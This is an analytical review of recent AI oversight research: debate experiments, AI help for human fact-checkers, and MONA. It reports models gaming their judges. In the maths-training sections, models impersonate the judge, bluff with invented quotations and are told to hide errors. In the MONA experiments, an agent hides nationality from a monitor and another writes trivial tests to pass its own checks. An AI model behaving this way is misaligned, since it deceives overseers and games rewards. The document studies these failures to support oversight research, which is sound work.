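| Task | Stronger model / judge | Problems each solves alone, per cent | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
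| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 |

All the changes except those near zero are significant. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions is the kind of mistake that leads to reward hacking.

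Pairs gained when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. This also fits the DeepMind result that Gemini Pro 1.5 did not benefit from hearing copies of itself, although Elasky and colleagues do not try to reconcile the two studies. The gap in ability between the two models in a pair does not explain which pairs gained. On code, the larger Qwen pair gained with a gap of 8.5 points, while the smaller pair gained nothing with a gap of 13.2.

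The judge also has to check what the critic says. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The three judges that benefited kept checking in at least nine out of ten cases. But they were also among the more capable models, and with only five pairs it is hard to tell whether checking caused their success or is just something that better models do.

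In the pairs where the critic raised the judge's score, that score was within three points of the critic's own. A developer could have done almost as well by using the critic's verdict without a judge. That would be safe only if the critic could be trusted, and nobody had trained these critics to win. As in the earlier studies, rebuttals added nothing. Judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether they saw only the opening statements or the whole debate.

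*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same findings, advises developers to check whether the critic is better than the judge at each new kind of task. The advice is sensible, but when nobody knows the answers, developers would have to run the check on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the result carries over.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares human and model judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and the judges said which statement they believed before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges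 to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. In total, 507 people took part in the experiments.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028) but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over by asking some people a different question on the same topic. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the result is not evidence of transfer because the p-value was 1.0.

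The results for models were more mixed than the title suggests. When the researchers did not give the models a mistaken initial view, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). In most other settings, debate did not improve the models' results nearly as much as it improved the humans'.

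The people had many more mistakes to correct, because they began below the 50 per cent accuracy that guessing would give, while these two models began near 85 per cent. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate before reading a debate than the people were afterwards, so the experiment does not show that people are better judges than models. It also shows that current "weak" models are a poor imitation of a layperson, because they already know much of what a layperson would have to learn from the debate.

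Using several judges widened the gap between people and models. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining model judges significantly improved on the group's starting accuracy, however many took part. Discussion sometimes did harm, because in panels of similar judges a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

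### Cooperation instead of debate

If a weak judge cannot follow a dispute, the AIs could try to resolve it themselves. Jiang and colleagues presented a protocol for this in July 2026. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

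The researchers tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions, keeping only those on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. They used two pairs of strong models, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges. The average results were:

| Method | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who do not see each other's arguments | 57.0 |
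| Cooperative resolution | 62.1 |
| The more accurate strong model, without a judge | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random, and worse than letting the judge read two independent arguments. Cooperation beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of models and test sets, significantly in eight. The researchers also varied the judge for one pair of strong models. The weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger groups of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate with debate.

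Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the pattern. A judge with no ability picks one of the two answers at random and is right half the time. If the models agree on the right answer more often than that, a judge who simply accepts their answer will do better. This advantage shrinks as the judge gets better at telling good arguments from bad.

But the judge then contributes almost nothing. The two models reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, whether it was right or wrong. On average, the developers would have done slightly better by asking the more accurate model alone, though they would have had to know which model that was.

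Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would defeat both protocols. That seems too pessimistic about debate. Two copies of a dishonest model could agree on a false answer and a weak judge would accept it, whereas in a debate one copy would be rewarded for exposing the other. The coin-toss result is still a serious warning, because a model gets no reward for exposing a lie if the judge cannot tell that it has done so.

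## Does training by debate stop a model from fooling its judge?

A judge that copes well with untrained debaters may still fail once training rewards them for winning. Kenton and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in August 2026, training a model on maths problems against a weaker judge. When the model faced an opponent, the judge stayed reliable for longer and the model became slightly better at maths, but the opponent learned tricks of its own.

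### One model in two roles

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems. The model under training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers chose this setup to imitate a company that uses its previous model to supervise the training of the next.

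The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. Half served for training and half for validation. The researchers had the correct answers but used them mainly to measure progress. They compared four ways of training:

- A, the baseline: Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. This is ordinary RLAIF.
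- AB: Bob reads Alice's solution and writes a critique before the judge decides.
- ABA: Alice also replies to Bob's critique.
- Verified rewards: a program compares Alice's answer with the correct one, and there is no judge. This gives a rough upper limit for the other three.

The same model plays Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each role. Both reason privately before they write. The judge then votes eight times independently. Alice's reward is the share of votes she receives, and Bob's is the remainder, so if Alice gets six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. In ABA, Alice's reply gets the same reward as her solution.

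For each problem, the training software picks one turn at random to improve. If it picks the critique, it takes one solution from Alice and generates several critiques of it. The judge votes on each critique, and the update makes the more successful ones more likely. In AB, about half of the training examples therefore improve Alice and half improve Bob.

After training, the developers keep only Alice's first turn. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may lie, but they still count the protocol as working if Alice's solutions are accurate.

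### Measuring the judge's reliability

The researchers track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the correct answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness scores 0. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects.

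In the following invented example, Alice solves 75 of 100 problems correctly both early and late in training. In between, she learns to make her wrong solutions more convincing:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved, out of 75 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong solutions approved, out of 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Judge's accuracy | 90 per cent | 79 per cent |
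| MCC | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Alice's reward has gone up by a quarter although her maths is no better. The judge's accuracy still looks respectable, but it could have scored 75 per cent by approving every solution. MCC shows the problem more clearly. It also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC, which is slightly too broad. As Alice improves, she stops making obvious mistakes, and her remaining errors may be harder to spot even if she has learned no tricks. The evidence of hacking is much stronger when her reward rises while her accuracy falls.

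### What the baseline learned

Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy peaked early and then declined, while her reward kept rising. She wrote authoritatively, skipped difficult steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. She also inserted comments in the voice of the judge, or of Bob, who has no part in the baseline. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such impersonations 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent.

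In one of the published examples, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters in the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, so she counted only the possible selections from letters 1 to 7 and answered 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other remaining letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible selection gives 704.

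Alice also wrote in her solution that Bob "can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. The real judge repeated her assumption about letter 9 and approved the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

DeepMind's concern extends beyond maths to tasks such as coding. If a coding agent finds a way to alter the tests that determine its reward, and training repeatedly rewards this, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Kenton and colleagues consider preventing such supervision mistakes to be debate's main contribution to alignment. Their experiment measures these mistakes but doesn't test whether reducing them makes a model behave better elsewhere.

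### Two points of accuracy, or stability

With Bob present, the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. Late in training, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't show the impersonation and other hacking of the baseline. Her accuracy on the validation problems also reached a higher peak:

| Training | Peak accuracy, per cent | Lower end of the 95 per cent interval |
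|---|---|---|
| Baseline (A) | 72.63 | 71.74 |
| Debate (AB) | 74.74 | 73.69 |
| Verified rewards | 77.30 | 75.85 |

Debate gained 2.11 points over the baseline, and the gap between the baseline and verified rewards is 4.67 points. The paper's headline figure, that debate recovered 45 per cent of the performance gap, is the approximate ratio of these two numbers.

This percentage is much less certain than it looks. The upper limit comes from a single training run. If its true value were 75.85 per cent, the same 2.11 points would be 66 per cent of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but they concede this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also uses only three baseline runs and four debate runs, which differed in their word limits or prompts.

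Kenton and colleagues care more about stability than about the two extra points. They found each peak by checking against the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and would reach the baseline's 72.6 per cent only by luck. Under debate, accuracy levelled off after about 40 per cent of the training steps and stayed there, so training for too long did little harm.

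Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of the examples trained Alice's solutions. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. A baseline with the same low learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning.

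There is some evidence against this explanation. The researchers matched saved versions of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice's results improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Bob's until about 25 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently. If Alice had still been progressing towards the baseline's tricks, her later versions should have kept doing better against the same Bob. The experiment does not show what would happen in a much longer run.

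The study also found that tricks for fooling the judge generalise more easily than mathematical skills. With verified rewards, the model did much better on the training problems than on the validation problems, but with a judge this gap was much smaller. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, the gap grew a lot under verified rewards but only a little in the baseline. They suggest that the judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each question. A trick learned on a few vulnerable problems may then work on almost any problem, which would make it hard to remove hacking by cleaning up the training data.

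### A weaker judge

If the judge can't solve the problems alone, it has to rely more on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues created such a judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to under fifty words. It was least reliable in the baseline, more reliable with Bob's critique, and most reliable when Alice could also reply. Alice's accuracy rose in the same order. With the reply, it almost matched what the standard judge had achieved with Bob's critique alone.

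In preliminary runs, adding the reply made no difference for the standard judge, which is plausible because that judge was already holding up well. The weakened judge started with a lower MCC, but with the reply its MCC declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's did without one. The researchers infer that how fast a judge's MCC declines may matter more than where it starts, although a low MCC also slows learning.

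In the debates themselves, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge was easy to sway. His valid objections usually just pointed out copying mistakes. Alice replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read these exchanges, and Alice's first solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but admit that the players did not behave as they had hoped.

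These runs don't show whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on how far the judge lags behind the model, because weakening the judge changes both. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two, using much smaller models, simple arithmetic word problems and no opponent. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge's approval rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Even the best judge in the main experiments approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

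Across twelve pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less completely. In one comparison planned in advance, a judge with a larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters, but Wang cautions that twelve pairings are too few to separate its effect from that of the judge's lead. Nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas DeepMind is more interested in judges that are smaller than their models.

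### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also gave some players harmful instructions. They told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in her solution and reach a wrong answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they told Bob to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right.

At first Alice obeyed, often clumsily. In one solution she showed that none of the cases she had checked could work, then gave 1,024 as her answer anyway. Sometimes she revealed the plan by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. After more training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice with normal instructions, with or without Bob.

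With the weakened judge, even a pair of misled players reached roughly the usual peak accuracy for debate, although the judge performed worse. Bob's instructions amounted to collusion whenever Alice was wrong, but the rewards discouraged it because he lost reward for every vote he won for her. He kept inventing errors in correct solutions because he was rewarded for it.

The researchers rightly describe this as a relatively mild test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and it did so in the baseline too, so debate did not remove the instruction's effect. A model that had already acquired a harmful goal could hide it during training, and two such models could cooperate to deceive the judge. DeepMind's team accepts that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win, and plans to begin training with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

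### What the critic learned

The default instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. He often conceded early in training, but later he rarely did despite these instructions, because a concession earns almost nothing under a reward of 1 − *r*. A second version of the prompt, which openly told him to argue against Alice, produced the same behaviour.

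At his best, Bob did what the designers of debate intended. In one problem, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression. She calculated a lower limit for one quantity and assumed it could be reached. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that at this limit a certain equation has only one real root, whereas the problem needs three. The judge checked the point and correctly ruled against Alice. In another debate, Alice's solution was right, but Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the charge.

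Bob also learned to quibble over wording, for example by asking whether the numbers in a question were real or complex. This sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. Bob used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to rule against Alice because of some catastrophic flaw. DeepMind's team regards this as an attempt to hack the judge.

The word limit kept such attempts under control. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Bob became more aggressive at 150 words and could occasionally dominate, but Alice's accuracy held steady. In the preliminary runs without a limit, Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that models trained with debate will probably hack the judge by default if developers place no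 restrictions on them.

Part of Bob's advantage comes from going second. He can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that can survive any critique. This is useful up to a point because it forces Alice to be very convincing. But a cap on length also prevents Bob from fully explaining a subtle error, even when doing so would help the judge. A flaw in a long legal contract or a large software change may well take more than 150 words to explain.

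To find out whether Bob could have done better, the researchers froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So the model can learn to recognise wrong solutions, but learning to persuade the judge of the truth is harder. The judge's votes may be too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

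The first of these explanations fits a theoretical result from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which shows that even slight noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately harm learning through debate. The paper also shows that cooperating agents can sometimes help a learner more than opposing agents.

The rules of the experiment made the judge's task even harder. The verdict depends only on Alice's final answer, and a flaw in her reasoning doesn't prove that answer wrong. After Bob exposes a mistake, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is right anyway. Debate is attractive because it saves the judge effort, and this rule removes some of that saving.

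### Simpler methods and the price of debate

Kenton and colleagues tried two methods that need no opponent. In the first, the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions, a comparison that might have made wrong solutions easier to spot. Alice hacked this judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. In the second, Alice had to divide her solution into short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply. The researchers suspect that the format took up effort she needed for the maths.

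Two variants of debate also failed in preliminary runs. Allowing draws, or using an existing model as a critic without training it, gave results similar to the baseline or worse. The researchers conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential.

As a result, debate needs more training steps to reach its peak, and the software is more complicated. Because Alice and Bob share one set of weights, learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but using separate models would double the memory required. Even with the extra training, debate's accuracy levelled off below that of training with verified rewards, and the researchers don't know why.

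### Why other experiments came out differently

In an earlier and narrower study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not see. They assigned each debater an answer, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants brought no improvement.

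The debaters in that study learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. But rebuttals seemed to matter little, since judges were right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Because the debaters could not choose their answers, the study could not show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate, which is what DeepMind wanted to know.

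In 2026, Wells and colleagues tested a setup much closer to DeepMind's design, with reinforcement learning, maths problems and a weaker judge, and found that hacking got worse. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When the critic spoke twice and had the last word, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only when nobody could reply.

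A model can learn even from a judge who is being fooled. If a persuasive critic leads the judge to approve only 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. Both studies therefore support the view that debate can improve the solutions, but their findings differ on what happens to the judge.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The model in Wells and colleagues' study could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why its reasoning was restricted to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, an honest critic has few real errors to find, and the easiest way to win more often is to attack correct work. DeepMind's problems were hard enough that both players could improve. DeepMind's strict word limit probably helped too,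 given what happened in the runs without one. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

In 2026, a third group, Gould and colleagues at the research organisation Arcadia Alignment, imitated the effects of training without training a model. They generated many responses and selected the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, which let them vary how strongly they selected for each player's success. The model calls cost about $500 per question, and the main analysis covered only 28 questions, taken from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

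Selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made the programming answers less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference to solution accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic helped on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

One of the published critiques also shows that an argument can persuade the judge despite containing an error. A program had to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the proposed formula gives 6. A weak critique wrongly confirmed this number. A stronger one said the answer should be 4, and the judge then gave the solution no chance of being correct. The right answer is 5, so the critic was right that the formula fails,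 but the judge didn't notice the mistake in its counterexample.

The main features of the four experiments compare as follows:

| Study | How the debaters improve | Who chooses the answer | What happens to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training on the more successful speeches | The researchers | Becomes 4 points more accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | The model | Falls for spurious critiques |
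| Arcadia Alignment | Selection from many samples | The model | Resists hacking better with a critic, trained or not |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | The model | Stays reliable for longer, with a word limit |

The sharpest disagreement is about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough on most questions, whereas DeepMind's untrained critics did no better than the baseline. A likely reason is that Arcadia's method, selecting among samples, can only bring out behaviour the model already shows, one question at a time. It cannot teach Alice a trick on one problem that she then uses on all the others, and in DeepMind's experiment such tricks spread more easily than mathematical skill. A fixed critic may handle the mistakes Alice makes now but fail against a trick she develops over thousands of training steps. Gould and colleagues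 acknowledge this limitation and plan to compare their method with full training runs.

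## How does DeepMind help human raters, and what if they cannot spot the fault?

DeepMind used a language model as the judge in its debate training, but its researchers have also tested AI help for human raters on a fact-checking task. Another project, MONA, addresses faults that the overseer could not notice even with all the available help. It changes how the agent learns so that training no longer rewards certain hidden faults. Both projects are smaller than the work on debate, which takes up most of the amplified oversight team's effort, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

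### Who should rate which sentence?

The fact-checking study in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They could search the web, but the researchers had not selected them for skill at fact-checking.

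The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that had learned the task from human demonstrations. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual participants. Five or six people rated each sentence on average, and their majority verdict was right 80.6 per cent of the time (an appendix gives 84.7).

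People rated sentences less accurately than the AI overall, but more accurately when the AI was unsure. Hybridisation therefore keeps the AI's rating when its confidence is high and uses the human rating when it is low. To measure confidence, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and calculated what share of the rest agreed with the majority. Suppose 40 answers remain. If 36 of them call the sentence accurate, the AI's confidence is 90 per cent and its rating stands. If only 22 do, its confidence is 55 per cent, which is below the threshold of 62 per cent, so people decide.

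This rule sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. The AI judged about 169 of them correctly (60.5 per cent), and the human majority about 200 (71.3 per cent). Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human ones therefore produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the researchers chose the threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, which makes it less likely that the gain came from a lucky choice of threshold. Hybridisation can work on other tasks if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well and if people and the AI tend to err on different items.

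### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave people the AI's help on the uncertain sentences. This could easily have backfired, because the AI was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was helping. Ten separate groups took part, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right in three of the groups, in per cent:

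| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The 45 per cent is an estimate from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw everything did very well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than people without help. This overtrust, which the study calls over-reliance, almost cancelled out the benefit. Showing a verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also caused overtrust. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

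The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The most likely explanation is that finding sources and drawing conclusions from them are different skills. An AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found a useful web page, and a rater who sees only the quotation has to decide what it implies. A program also checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, so the AI could not invent one. Search results without selected quotations brought almost no improvement (68.7 per cent), which suggests that selecting the quotations saved raters work.

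Raters overtrusted the AI even though the instructions told them repeatedly that it could be wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed it when it was wrong.

The advantage of quotations over no help has a p-value of 0.023. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006, so this result on its own is only suggestive. The evidence for overtrust is much stronger (p < 0.001).

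One group of raters saw a simple form of debate, with two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than people without help, though the difference was not significant. They showed no overtrust, but they also did no better when the AI was right, so they may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as any other form of help. Nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides, and there were no rebuttals, so the result is weak evidence about trained debaters. It does suggest that a human judge can stop paying attention if the debate is too long.

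### What changes when the raters improve

Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with the same pool of raters, who now had more practice. Without help, individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004). Shah and Farquhar summarise the study as showing that reasoning and confidence can lead to overtrust and reduce overall accuracy. That is true of the practised raters, but in the earlier round overtrust only offset the gains.

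Hybridisation achieved the study's best result, 91.3 per cent, when people had the AI's quotations, compared with 89.3 per cent when they had no help. But the people with quotations rated later, and many could have taken part before. In the final round, hybridisation reached 90.3 per cent with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with quotations. So practice may also account for half or more of the two-point gain.

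Experiments with model judges would have missed this change, because a model with fixed weights does not improve between rounds. They also cannot show how far people defer to a confidence score, or whether people and AI systems make different mistakes. A weaker model from the same family may well share the stronger model's errors, in which case hybridisation would help little. Answering these questions requires human participants, though the answers may apply only to a particular group of raters at a particular time.

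The study leaves open what to do when the AI is far stronger than the rater. Even with help, people who rated every sentence did not match the AI's accuracy. Their ratings helped only because the researchers could find a set of sentences on which people were still more accurate than the AI. As the AI improves, this set may shrink or disappear. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain the authority on what people want. This is plausible, but a fact-checking task does not test it.

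The confidence measure would also be a weak safeguard against a model that deceives its overseers. An AI that makes the same mistake in all 50 runs has a confidence of 100 per cent, so no human would see the sentence. Checking quotations word for word would not stop a deceptive AI from leaving out the ones that contradict it. The team behind this research has left DeepMind to continue it at Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. The nonprofit's first aim is to build better judges.

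### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Some faults are hard to see because they are spread over several steps. An agent might first weaken a test, then write a program that passes it. Each step may look acceptable, but together they earn a high reward for bad work. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, where an agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the high reward. The reward hacking in the maths experiment was single-step, because the judge only had to accept one bad answer.

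MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies that humans understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Debate and rater assistance are meant to expand that area, while MONA removes the reward for using strategies outside it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, training favours the action that maximises

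*r*ₜ + E[γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …]

E stands for the average over what may happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

*r*ᴵₜ + *r*ᴬₜ

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

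### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on invented loan applications, with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model as the agent. The agent first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its own summary. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, so a second model read the summaries and deducted up to 1 point for any hint of nationality.

They also created a strong incentive to use nationality. In the invented data, accepting every Welsh applicant and rejecting every English one was always correct, while deciding by whether income exceeded expenses was correct only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

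An agent can get more reward by conveying the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one pair of examples, the applicant is a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent described these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income. The monitor looked for references to nationality, so it had nothing to flag.

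The table compares the credit each method gives to a neutral summary and to one that reveals nationality perfectly through its tone, with γ set to 1:

| | Neutral summary | Summary with hidden nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's deduction | 0 | 0 |
| Best average reward for the later decision | 0.4 | 1 |
| Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 1 |
| Credit under MONA | 0 | 0 |

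Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the code by 0.6 points, even though the monitor detects nothing wrong. MONA gives the summary no credit for the decision that follows, so the code brings no advantage. Both methods use the same rewards and monitor, and differ only in whether the reward for the decision also counts towards the summary.

The trained agents behaved as this calculation predicts. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. The monitor deducted less than 0.002 on average from each agent's score. When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely moved, which confirms that only the ordinary agent relied on nationality.

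In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information in code. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. If so, the code would have appeared even without the monitor, because the reward for the decision was enough to produce it.

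### Why not write bad tests anyway?

A second experiment raises a doubt about the argument. The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted its input correctly. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on self-written tests, but higher on good tests that the researchers had withheld.

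Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked why the MONA agent did not also write trivial tests, since these are still correct and should score just as well. Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, replied that the agent has no incentive to write them, and that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this realistic, because a human who does not recognise the hack may still find ten identical tests odd.

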